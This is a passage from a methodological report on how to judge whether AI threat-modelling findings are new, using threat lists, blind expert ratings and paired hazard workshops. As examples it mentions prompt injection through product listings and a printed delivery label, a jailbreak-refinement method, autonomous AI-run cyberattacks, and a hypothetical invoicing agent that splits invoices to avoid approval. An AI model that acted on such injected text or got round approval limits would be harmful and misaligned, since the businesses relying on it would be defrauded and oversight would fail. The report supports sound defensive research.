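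Their 94% agreement is not very informative, because one annotator marked everything Distinct and the other marked all but one Distinct. With those ratings, they were bound to agree on 15 of 16. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, is zero. Kappa can be low on lopsided samples even when annotators mostly agree, so a zero doesn't mean that they were careless. But nobody gave them a known duplicate or an impossible threat, so there is no evidence that they would have caught one.

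### Why no row counted as an addition

The claim that STRIDE-GPT added nothing rests on a much looser matching rule than the claim that it missed 16 threats. A catalogue threat needed rows covering its core failure and effect to count as even partly matched. But a STRIDE-GPT row counted as matched if it supported just one catalogue threat, so anything else in the row could go unnoticed.

Suppose a row describes a merchant's employee copying a signing key from a backup. The catalogue has a threat in which an attacker steals signing keys by compromising a computer or its memory, so the row maps to it easily and the comparison would record nothing new. But a developer could protect the computer and leave the backup exposed, so these are two findings under the rule that separates one software vulnerability from another.

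Broad catalogue entries make this more likely. The catalogue's first threat covers misleading text that reaches an agent through any of four entry points: product listings, messages from other agents, a document store or the results of shared tools. A developer could close one of these without closing the others. The 124 rows mapped to 32 threats, an average of almost four rows per threat. Many of these rows surely repeat one another, since the five runs described nearly the same system, but some may have contained a route that the catalogue lacks.

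Aviv and colleagues wrote the catalogue and also decided that all 124 rows had a match. They chose the baseline tool, wrote its inputs and set the match rules too. They took precautions, such as using a different model to judge the output from the one that had generated it, and they admit that giving both methods the same definitions may have increased the overlap. Counting Partial matches as covered makes the catalogue look less original, but the unchecked None labels make it look more original, and the loose mapping of rows makes it look more complete.

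The catalogue's threats are numbered in order through its five families, except that numbers 45 to 48 are scattered among four of them. The authors probably added these four after numbering the first 44. Nothing suggests that they came from STRIDE-GPT, but the study doesn't say when the catalogue was closed, so readers can't rule that out.

### A stronger comparison

The easiest improvement would be to check the None labels. Comparing 16 threats with 124 rows gives 1,984 pairs, which would take one person about five and a half hours at ten seconds a pair. The reviewers shouldn't know what the judge decided. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of model judges' decisions without seeing the judges' labels or which model had produced each answer. The paper also compared the judges' agreement with the experts to the experts'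 agreement with one another.

An outside team could close both lists to new entries on a stated date, split broad entries until each describes one pathway, and rewrite them all in the same style. It would then shuffle the lists together and add some known duplicates and some threats that AP2 makes impossible. Experts who don't know the source of any item would group those that describe the same pathway. The team would reveal which groups contained threats from both methods, and which from only one, after the experts had finished. The same standard for a match would then apply whichever list was being compared with the other, and the team could use the planted items to check how reliable the experts were.

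The judge should also be able to answer "unknown". In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), GPT-5.5 could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the researchers tracked the "unknown" answers separately as a warning about the judge. They also did not count unmatched findings as false, because their list of known flaws was incomplete. Findings that don't match the AP2 catalogue shouldn't be counted as false either, since nobody knows how many threats to AP2 the catalogue lacks.

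Running STRIDE-GPT on each deployment until no new threats appear would separate the threats the tool can't find from those it happened to omit in a given run. Reporting coverage by severity would also help. Eight of the 48 threats reached the study's High band, and a baseline that missed three of those would be more worrying than one that missed ten minor ones.

None of these changes would show that MAESTRO itself led to the 16, because a research team used MAESTRO while an automated tool used STRIDE. Testing that would require a controlled experiment in which people use each method.

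## Comparing findings with ATT&amp;CK, ATLAS and the MIT AI Risk Repository

The AP2 researchers set up their own baseline. A team can instead use a published threat list that other people maintain. For AI harm pathways, ATT&CK, ATLAS and the MIT AI Risk Repository are obvious choices. The first two record how attackers operate, and the third collects risks that researchers have written about. Because the lists contain different kinds of entries, a finding can be new compared with one list but not another.

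### What the lists record

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK and ATLAS. ATT&CK catalogues the behaviour of people who break into computer systems, at three levels. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as reaching more machines on a network. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as logging in through a remote service, and a sub-technique is a more specific version, such as logging in through one kind of remote service. ATLAS has the same structure but covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. Each entry in the MIT repository describes a risk that its maintainers took from a published framework and classified by cause and type of harm.

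The ATT&CK figures below come from the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) and cover only company networks, since phones and industrial control systems have their own, smaller lists. The ATLAS count comes from a data file of 27 May (MITRE, 2026). *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT list.

| | ATT&CK | ATLAS | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
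| Size | 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques | 16 tactics, 101 techniques | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks |
| Date | October 2026 (version 20) | May 2026 | March 2026 |
| Usual ground for an entry | Attackers have done it | It has at least worked in research | A published framework names it |
| Changes | A major version about every six months | Monthly releases | Grew from 967 risks and 43 frameworks in an earlier edition |

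A catalogue's criteria for including an entry matter most when someone wants to call a finding new. In February, MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so an attack that nobody has yet carried out will normally be absent, however well known the idea is. ATLAS is more permissive. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has a maturity level, and "feasible" requires only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the list by maturity. The MIT repository requires no demonstration. It can also include the same risk from several frameworks, so its total of 1,725 is not the number of different risks.

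A technique usually corresponds to one step of a harm pathway, so a complete candidate will rarely restate a single technique entry. The closest entries to whole pathways are ATT&CK's 61 records of real campaigns and ATLAS's case studies. A team should compare its complete candidates with those and use the techniques to check individual steps. Otherwise it will classify almost every candidate as a recombination.

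A harm pathway can also be missing from a list because it is outside the list's scope. ATT&CK and ATLAS cover attacks. The invoicing agent that enters a false delivery confirmation has no attacker behind it, so it falls outside both, and its absence from them doesn't show that it is new.

### The search for threats missing from ATLAS

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) looked for threats that ATLAS lacked. They started with the 26 attack scenarios then in ATLAS and added 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and 55 from research papers. They also searched the code repositories of more than 800 machine-learning projects for reported vulnerabilities.

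They describe several threats as "beyond current ATLAS coverage". These include model theft through commercial interfaces, leakage of memorised training data, and a method of refining jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The method has the target model compare candidate prompts and uses the comparisons to improve them.

The incident records could not have revealed a missing technique, because of how the researchers selected them. A keyword search of the database returned 254 attacks. The researchers kept the 18 that showed tactics or techniques already in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12. If any of the other 236 used a technique missing from both lists, the filter excluded it, though most of them probably weren't attacks on AI systems, since "attack" was one of the search terms. The 12 remaining incidents can only show that ATLAS lacked 12 case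 studies.

Tek Fog, an app for manipulating political opinion in India, shows how much a mapping can leave out. It hijacked trending topics, phished inactive WhatsApp accounts and helped build a database of citizens to harass. Foundjem and colleagues coded it as four known techniques: establishing accounts, using valid accounts, creating a proxy model from a pre-trained one, and exfiltrating data. None of these techniques describes political manipulation. The proxy-model code also seems to rest on a guess, since the paper says only that the app "may use" a language model such as GPT-2.

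The code repositories had a similar limitation. An automated classifier sorted 834 vulnerabilities into eight threat classes drawn from the existing lists, and GPT-4o reconsidered the cases where the classifier was unsure. On 200 vulnerabilities that people had labelled, this second step raised the average score per class, which combines precision and recall, from 0.71 to 0.87. The sorting improved, but a classifier with eight labels can't identify a threat that needs a ninth. The vulnerabilities were also flaws in particular products, with their own CVE identifiers, while ATLAS records methods of attack, so we shouldn't expect it to list a faulty version of one software library.

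The research papers offered the best chance of finding a missing technique. The search returned 4,820 articles, and GPT-4o extracted threats from a random sample of 300. Any threat it found was already public, so "unreported" can mean only that ATLAS didn't have it, and even that is doubtful for some of the examples. ATLAS has a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", so stealing a model through a commercial interface is probably a new instance of a known technique. The preference-guided jailbreak may have a better claim to being new, but a judge would have to decide whether a new way of composing a jailbreak is a new technique.

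The claim is weaker still because the researchers compared their findings with a version of ATLAS that had 52 techniques. MITRE had expanded it to 66 by September 2025, about three months before their paper appeared. The researchers report excellent agreement between two security professionals (a kappa of 0.93), but the two were checking where in a system each vulnerability arises, not whether ATLAS already covered it. The study found case studies that ATLAS lacked, but it has not established that the techniques were missing too.

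### What developers and researchers are said to overlook

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that people write about with the harms that later make the news. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards, which describe published models, from the hosting site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. GPT-4o extracted 3,588 risks from the 2,672 cards with unique sections, and the researchers merged these by hand into 2,863.

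They then sorted three collections into the same seven categories: every risk mentioned in the model cards, including copies; the 967 risks then in the MIT repository; and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table gives each collection's shares for four of the categories.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
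| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, which they call blind spots. However, a smaller share does not mean that a topic is missing. Malicious use makes up 17% of the MIT repository, or about 164 entries, and 4% of the developers' mentions, or about 1,500 of 37,401.

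A complete list could fail this comparison. Suppose a product can cause harm in exactly ten ways and a threat model lists each of them once. Fraud is one of the ten, so it makes up 10% of the list. If fraud then accounts for 22% of incidents, it appears underrepresented, although nothing is missing from the list. The comparison measures emphasis, which a list that names each risk once cannot show.

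Another problem with the developers' shares is that the 37,401 mentions come from 9,668 cards, most of which are copies. If thousands of people adapt one popular model and keep its paragraph on bias, that paragraph counts thousands of times. The shares therefore reflect which card people copied more than what developers worry about.

For the researchers, the gap in malicious use is only five percentage points, and labelling could account for some of it, because people categorised the risks in the MIT repository while GPT-4o categorised the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time, but it put 32 of the 967 risks under malicious use when people had put them elsewhere. That is about three percentage points, before subtracting any errors in the other direction. Rao and colleagues reply that many of these weren't mistakes,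 because a risk can belong to two categories. That's fair, but then part of the gap depends on which of two acceptable labels was chosen.

The developers' gap of 18 points is too large to explain in this way. Model cards probably do cover fraud too little, and a company that based its threat model on them would give fraud too little weight. Checking whether the cards omit any particular fraud would require matching incidents to risks one at a time.

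### A mapping procedure

A team comparing its findings with one of these lists can avoid most of these problems by working in a fixed order.

1. Freeze the version before the exercise begins, and keep a copy. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes how ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic became two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, so counts by tactic from before and after don't line up. In October, MITRE brought back a technique for attacking phones that had last appeared in version 11. A finding that matched it would have looked new against any of the eight versions in between.

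2. Write the match rule. It should state which level of the list counts, whether several entries may combine to make a match, and how coders label partial matches, as the AP2 researchers did for each threat. It also needs a label for candidates outside the list's scope, such as the false delivery confirmation.

3. Have two people code every candidate separately. They shouldn't know which method produced it or what the other coder decided. If a model does the first pass, they should check its rejections as well as its matches.

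4. Report how often the coders agreed, and what their disagreements do to the result. Suppose two coders compare the 34 usable candidates from the invented invoicing exercise with ATLAS. They agree that 21 match and 8 don't, and they disagree about the other 5. Their agreement is 85%, with a kappa of about 0.66, which sounds respectable. But the number of unmatched candidates is 8 if both coders must agree and 13 if one is enough.

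5. List the residue, meaning the candidates that matched nothing, in full. Each should come with the closest entry and the element that was missing from it, so that a reader can dispute the decision.

6. Search the wider literature for the residue before calling anything new. The search should cover research papers, incident reports and other threat lists, and it should look for the mechanism and not just the candidate's wording. Whatever survives is new as far as those sources go, on the date of the search.

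A percentage is the least useful result for anyone who has to change a test, but a team in a hurry will be tempted to stop there because the last two steps take the most work.

### One candidate at two levels of detail

One candidate from the invoicing workshop is a delivery label whose printed instruction makes the AI agent send out the customer list. Whether this candidate counts as new depends on how detailed the list it is compared with is. The first entry below is one of the MIT repository's seven domains, and the second is invented.

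| Level | Closest entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Privacy and security | Already covered |
| Narrow | An instruction hidden in the body of an email makes the agent send out payment records | New |

The broad entry would also cover a model that repeats a patient's details from its training data, though a safeguard against that would not stop the instruction in the label. With only seven domains, almost any finding would match one. Under the narrow list, the team could move the instruction from the label to a PDF footer, a calendar invitation and a file name, and claim three more discoveries. If the agent's developer can block all four versions with one filter, they are a single finding tested in four places.

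Rao and colleagues show the first error on a large scale. They sorted the same developers' risks with two taxonomies, Google DeepMind's and an extended version of the MIT repository's. DeepMind's has no category for system failures and limitations, so most of those risks went under representation and toxicity, which held over 62% of the total. The extended MIT taxonomy does have that category, and it put 44% of the risks under discrimination and toxicity and 37% under system failures. An analyst who saw only the DeepMind result might have concluded that developers rarely think about unreliable models.

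The rule that a baseline entry should be about as broad as one safeguard also applies to public lists. Each entry has to be checked separately because a single list can contain both broad and specific entries. For example, Rao and colleagues found that the risks developers reported included both "makes mistakes" and poor performance on images with JPEG artefacts.

A coder who only ticks categories cannot record that an entry is much vaguer than the candidate. Coding each candidate at a broad and a narrow level solves this with little extra work. If a candidate matches at the broad level but not the narrow one, the coders know to look for a missing detail rather than a missing kind of threat.

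### What a complete match can hide

A list can be inadequate even when every finding matches an entry in it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They recorded 13,873 observations of what the account holders did with Claude, and every one mapped to ATT&CK version 18, which would usually be taken to mean that ATT&CK had no gap.

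They nevertheless argue that ATT&CK missed what distinguished the most dangerous users. It had no identifiers for an AI system that runs a whole attack on its own, decides where to go next, or acts without a person approving each step. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the highest possible risk score, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk users. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). The risk score is Anthropic's own composite, so the exact correlation deserves some caution.

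The perfect match is also less impressive than it looks, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to map to ATT&CK. This filter is less severe than the one in the ATLAS study, since an account that lacks detail doesn't necessarily lack a match, but it may still have removed some unusual cases.

A technique entry describes what happens but not who does it, how fast or at what cost. A person who lists the accounts on one network in an afternoon is using the same technique as an AI agent that does it on a thousand networks in an hour. Defenders who rely on noticing the intruder before the next step might catch the person and miss the agent. As with the flood of forged letters, a team can fix this in its own records by adding the actor, speed and cost beside each ATT&CK identifier.

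MITRE has begun to extend the list. The security company SCYTHE notes that version 19 added an AI-orchestrated campaign and techniques such as "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", and version 20 added more AI-related techniques. Judging by their names, those two version 19 techniques cover what attackers use AI for, not how much they delegate to it.

New threats also take time to reach the lists. According to MITRE's *Version History* (2026), version 18 of ATT&CK appeared on 28 October 2025 and version 19 on 28 April 2026, and the smaller releases in between don't typically add content. A technique first observed in early November would normally have waited almost six months to be added. ATLAS's monthly releases shorten the wait, but somebody still has to notice the technique, write it up and submit it. During that time, a workshop can report as new a threat that specialists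 have been discussing for months.

### The case for public lists, and the case against

The main advantage of a public list is that the team can't reword it to suit the result. MITRE also keeps old versions of ATT&CK online, so anyone can download the version that a published mapping used and repeat the work. Shared identifiers show when different attacks have a step in common. MITRE (2026) mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS and identified techniques on which the attackers depended. A safeguard against one of these techniques may stop several pathways, which would not be obvious from separate reports.

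The disadvantage is that people start trying to cover the list instead of looking for what it leaves out. A team could write one candidate for each of ATLAS's 101 techniques and report complete coverage without finding a single new technique, because every candidate came from the list. Managers like to see coverage figures rise, and a workshop that spends a day on one strange idea has no similar figure to report.

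Each list also tends to miss what its sources miss. ATT&CK depends on attacks that somebody detected and reported. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for helping to expand ATLAS. Five are banks, several sell security products, and one runs hospitals. These organisations know a great deal about attacks on large companies but probably less about attacks on individuals, such as a phone call to a pensioner in a grandchild's cloned voice. The MIT repository draws on 74 frameworks, but they are not independent, because people who write frameworks read one another's. The repository's own classification by type of harm developed from DeepMind's.

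These lists are much better at refuting a claim of novelty than at supporting one. A detailed match settles the matter because it shows that the pathway was already listed on a known date. If there is no match, the pathway may be new, but it may also be outside the list's scope, waiting to be published, or missing because no contributor has ever had the problem. Participants should not use the lists during the workshop, and coders should consult them afterwards. Participants will propose some pathways that are already listed, but removing those takes a few minutes, while nobody can add back the ideas that participants never had because they were busy filling in the lists' categories.

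## Blind expert ratings of originality and plausibility

Threat lists can't show whether a pathway missing from them could happen, so if nobody has tried it, a team usually has to ask experts. Experts may also recognise an idea that specialists have discussed but no list includes. Psychologists have spent decades working out how to get reliable expert judgments like these, mostly about collages, stories and poems.

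### What agreement between judges means

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the consensual assessment technique, in which a product counts as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is. The technique avoids defining creativity by objective criteria.

In the procedure described in *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011), the judges work alone, without training or a definition of creativity from the researcher. Each sees the products in a different random order, because a shared order could produce agreement by itself. They compare the products with one another rather than with the great works of the field. When the task is new, they rate technical skill separately, so that the researcher can check that "creative" doesn't just mean "well made".

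The judges know little about who made each product, because that information can affect their ratings. In one experiment, judges who were told the artists' ages, whether true or false, gave children's collages higher creativity ratings than judges who were told no ages.

Researchers then calculate how reliable the panel is. For *n* judges whose ratings have an average correlation of *r* between pairs:

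reliability = *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Researchers usually accept an inter-rater reliability of 0.70 or more. This figure measures the reliability of the panel's average rating rather than of individual judges' ratings, so a large panel can score well even if any two of its judges barely agree. Ten judges reach 0.70 with an average correlation of only 0.19. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reports a study in which 106 students and ten expert poets rated poems. Reliability was 0.94 for the students and 0.83 for the poets, but the students' figure fell to 0.53 when their panel was also reduced to ten.

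Reliable judges may also use different parts of the scale. Suppose one rater gives three pathways 7, 8 and 9 for plausibility, and another gives them 5, 6 and 7. Their ratings correlate perfectly, but if a pathway needs a 7 to pass, the first rater passes all three and the second passes one. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic in this field, measures consistency, so it would not show this difference. A team that plans to use a cut-off needs a measure of absolute agreement, such as the version of the intraclass correlation that counts a difference in level as disagreement.

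In Amabile's technique, a product counts as creative if suitable judges agree that it is, so their agreement needs no further check. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the plausibility of harm pathways, because experts can agree and be wrong. If the invoicing agent's permissions stop at $500, it can't release $1 million, even if five experts agree that it could. The reasoning fits originality ratings better, as long as they measure how much a pathway surprises a specialist and not whether it is on a list.

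### Research ideas, before and after someone tried them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a large blind comparison that threat modellers could learn from. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. For each human idea, an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The system had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded about 95% as near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A third group consisted of the best AI ideas, picked by hand by one of the study's researchers.

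Human and AI writers filled in the same template, with fields such as the problem, the method and a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and a researcher checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts could tell the AI ideas from the human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The blinding wasn't perfect, because the AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. This would have favored the AI ideas if reviewers took length as a sign of careful thought.

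Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. Human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, AI ideas 5.64 and hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. The difference held whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the writers ranked the ideas they submitted in the top 43% of their past ideas.

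The reviewers agreed much less about individual ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement by the same measure was 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024, two large AI conferences where reviewers read finished papers.

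These results are compatible because each group's average rested on more than 100 reviews, while each idea had only two to four. A panel can therefore show that one method's candidates seem more original on average without reliably identifying which candidates are original. A gap-finding team needs to know which ones are, because it has to decide which pathways to test.

Si and colleagues also tried AI judges, which did no better. The best one matched the experts' sorting 53.3% of the time. Those were 2024 models, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) still cites evidence that AI-written reviews pay less attention to novelty than experts' reviews do.

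In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
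|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 ideas the final differences weren't statistically significant. An idea's score beforehand was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards.

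The drop is mostly because reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see the results, the missing comparisons and the computing costs. Six of the AI projects also replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion.

The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because testing a method doesn't make it less new. Other researchers had published more by then, but this affected the human ideas equally, and their novelty scores barely fell. Perhaps the early reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel because those ideas sounded promising. Or perhaps a vaguely described method seems new until somebody has to build it. Both explanations are worrying for threat modellers, because their candidates are often vague and promising.

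The 2024 ranking is out of date because it covers one model from that year, and it applies to only one narrow kind of research. *Measuring the Gap* instead examines whether AI ideas as a whole are distributed like those in published papers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still treats predicting an idea's outcome without carrying it out as an open problem.

### Expert ratings of threats

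JP Morgan Chase's tool Auspex uses a language model to write threat scenarios from a diagram of a computer system. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Auspex* by asking eight of the bank's security experts to rate 246 scenarios. Each expert rated the scenarios for one real banking system that they had already threat-modelled by hand. They said how far they agreed that each scenario was a realistic threat, and separately whether it was a false positive, defined as a threat that is "not actual" or not possible.

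| | Not realistic | Neutral | Realistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 66 | 3 | 16 | 85 |
| Not a false positive | 7 | 28 | 126 | 161 |
| Total | 73 | 31 | 142 | 246 |

The experts rated 58% of the scenarios as realistic, but only 51% as both realistic and not a false positive. They called 16 scenarios both realistic and false positives, which seems contradictory. They may have thought that such attacks could happen in general but that the bank's safeguards already stopped them. Rating forms should include an instruction on whether to take existing safeguards into account.

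The study shows little more than that the scenarios seemed reasonable to the experts. The experts knew that Auspex had written them, and each scenario had only one rater, so agreement between raters couldn't be measured. They rated no threats from other sources, so we don't know how many of the experts' own threats would have passed. They also weren't asked about originality. Comparing Auspex's output with the experts' manual threat models would have directly checked what Auspex had added, but Crossman and colleagues decided not to use those models as an answer key because the experts' methods weren't standardised. That is a good reason not to count differences from the experts' models as errors, but the two could still have been compared using a written rule for what counts as a match.

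Grofsky (2025) tested AegisShield, another tool that writes threats, without using expert ratings. He compared more than 8,000 of its threats with 243 expert-written ones from 15 case studies, using cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. He found that the tool's threats were significantly aligned with the experts'. This is useful evidence that the tool produces the kinds of threats experts already know about. But a threat that the experts had missed would get a low score, much as nonsense would, so the measure can't identify discoveries.

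Neither test measured originality, and the scenarios in Auspex were threats to banking systems, not harms caused by AI. The annotators in the AP2 study judged threats to an AI system, but they could work out which method had produced each threat.

### A rating protocol

A rating exercise for AI harm pathways can borrow from both Amabile and Si. Suppose the invoicing company wants to rate the 13 candidates missing from its baseline list. An editor who takes no part in the rating rewrites each one in about 150 words, covering the same six elements in the same order. If a candidate has no stated target, the editor writes "not stated" rather than supplying one, because filling the gap would improve the candidate. The person who proposed the candidate confirms that its meaning hasn't changed. A few outsiders then guess which method produced each candidate, and if they do much better than chance,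 the editor rewrites the candidates again.

The team also mixes in decoys, items whose correct rating it already knows. Some are pathways from public threat lists, reworded to match the style of the other items. Others are impossible, such as one in which the agent releases a payment above its limit through a bank account it can't reach. Someone who knows the system has to confirm that these are impossible, since a team that has missed one pathway may well be wrong to rule out another.

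With seven known pathways and seven impossible ones included as decoys, the panel has 27 items to rate. A rater who calls the known pathways highly original probably doesn't know the field. One who finds the impossible ones plausible may be misreading the system or rushing through the form. The team should decide beforehand how many mistakes disqualify a rater, or it will be tempted to drop raters whose opinions it dislikes. Passing the test doesn't prove that a rater can spot subtler errors, because obvious decoys catch only careless or uninformed people.

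Each rater works alone, sees the pathways in a different random order, and scores originality and plausibility separately. For originality, the form can ask how surprised a specialist would be. Plausibility needs a tighter definition than Amabile would have allowed, because it is a factual question about a particular system. The form could ask whether the actor, given the stated access, could complete every step against the safeguards in place on a specified date.

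A single overall score is not enough to judge both originality and plausibility. In the 2024 study, reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. A panel that scored harm pathways in the same way would rank the most surprising ones highest, whether or not they could happen.

Averages across candidates are misleading too. In the invented example below, one rater scores four candidates from each of two methods, and a candidate passes if it gets at least 7 on both scales.

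| Method | Candidate | Originality | Plausibility | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent sends secret payment orders through the hum of the office printer | 9 | 2 | No |
| A | The agent persuades all the suppliers to adopt the same name, so that payments go astray | 8 | 3 | No |
| A | A fraudster forges a supplier's letter | 2 | 9 | No |
| A | A fraudster phones in a manager's cloned voice | 3 | 8 | No |
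| B | The agent splits a large invoice into small ones that it may release without approval | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| B | A supplier's AI agent learns which small overcharges the company's agent never questions, and adds them to every bill | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| B | A fraudster asks a public chatbot for the company's bank password and receives it | 2 | 3 | No |
| B | The agent turns on its owners and empties all their accounts | 3 | 2 | No |

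Method B is more useful than method A, even though A averages 5.5 on both scales and B averages 5.0. A has produced only strange ideas that wouldn't work and workable ideas that everyone already knows. B has produced two pathways worth testing, along with two bad suggestions that take a few minutes to read.

The same mistake can happen when a team averages across raters. If one rater gives a candidate 10 for originality and 4 for plausibility, and another gives it 4 and 10, both averages are 7 and the candidate passes, even though neither rater thinks it is both original and plausible. The team should apply the cut-offs to each rater's scores first and then count how many raters passed the candidate. It should also fix the cut-offs in advance and report how the results change if they move by a point. With cut-offs of 8 instead of 7, method B would have one success instead of two.

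### Objections to expert ratings

Experts can judge originality only against what they have read. One reviewer in the 2024 study called a combination of two techniques reasonably novel if nobody had tried it before, and admitted not knowing of any such work. Raters of harm pathways have the same problem, especially if they all come from one field. AI testers might find the false delivery confirmation quite original, whereas an auditor would recognise it as something dishonest employees do. A panel for the invoicing company should therefore include an auditor and a fraud investigator.

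The panel also shouldn't decide originality by majority. If four raters have never heard of a pathway and the fifth can produce a document that describes it, the pathway is known. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea wasn't new. A rating form should ask for the closest known case, and the team should check it. If no rater can name one, the team still has to search the literature, because five people not recalling a case is weak evidence that none exists.

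Raters may also call a pathway implausible merely because it is unfamiliar, which would remove the candidates the exercise was meant to find. The research-idea study offers some reassurance, because novelty and feasibility scores had almost no correlation (−0.07), so its reviewers didn't generally mark unusual ideas down as unworkable. The follow-up suggests that they were too generous to the AI's ideas. But security experts rating attacks may behave differently from researchers rating one another's projects.

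The best protection against mistaken plausibility ratings is to require raters to name the step they think would fail. A tester can check "the agent can't split an invoice" in an afternoon with a test account, but has no way to test "this would never happen." Testing every candidate would be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review of an idea, but roughly $2,700 in wages and bonuses to have one carried out, before computing costs. Ratings are therefore most useful for choosing the few candidates worth testing.

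Experts are also likely to disagree most about rare events, because few of them have seen one and they have to reason from different analogies. Adding raters makes the panel's average more stable but doesn't make up for this lack of experience. Some of the disagreement may come from an ambiguous question, since one rater may give a pathway a low score because a step is impossible, and another because it would happen once in 50 years. Asking separately whether a pathway could happen and how often would distinguish these reasons.

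If the raters still disagree, the team should report the split instead of dropping the candidate. A pathway that two out of five experts think is possible deserves a test if the test is cheap and safe. For pathways to mass harm, a full test may be expensive and dangerous, although testers can sometimes check individual steps. Without a full test, the decision maker has to act while the experts disagree, and should see each side's reasons as well as how many experts took each side.

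## Two hazard workshops at one clinic and the number of risks both missed

Experts can rate only the pathways that somebody has proposed, so their ratings can't be used to estimate how many pathways everyone missed. Two groups can estimate that number by searching the same system separately and checking how much their findings overlap. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports this kind of comparison at a London health service.

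### One service, two workshops

The service looks after people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients usually come in every six to eight weeks for a test of how quickly their blood clots, and a pharmacist uses the result to set the next dose.

Potts and colleagues recruited two groups of five people, each with three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. None had used a hazard-analysis method before. The groups met on the same day, in the same room, with the same facilitators, and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which ran from obtaining the patient list to concluding the appointment.

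One group spent two hours on the structured what-if technique (SWIFT). At each step, the facilitators asked what would happen if something went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the patient list. The other group then spent five and a half hours, excluding lunch, on healthcare failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA). Its members worked out how each step could fail and rated every failure for likelihood and severity. They combined the two ratings in a colour-coded matrix and used a decision tree to choose which amber and red failures needed further analysis.

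The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the HFMEA group listed 72. Two of the researchers independently compared the lists, at first classifying risks only as match or no match. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.48). Both had trouble classifying partial matches, so they added a category for them and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Match in the other list | SWIFT's 61 risks | HFMEA's 72 risks |
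|---|---|---|
| Full | 17 (28%) | 16 (22%) |
| Partial | 11 (18%) | 14 (19%) |
| None | 33 (54%) | 42 (58%) |

The two columns differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as a single entry. "Patient is unaware of invite" on the SWIFT list matched two HFMEA entries about different kinds of invitation, so it counts once for SWIFT and twice for HFMEA. A typical partial match paired SWIFT's entry on patients' transport needs with a broader HFMEA entry on special requirements.

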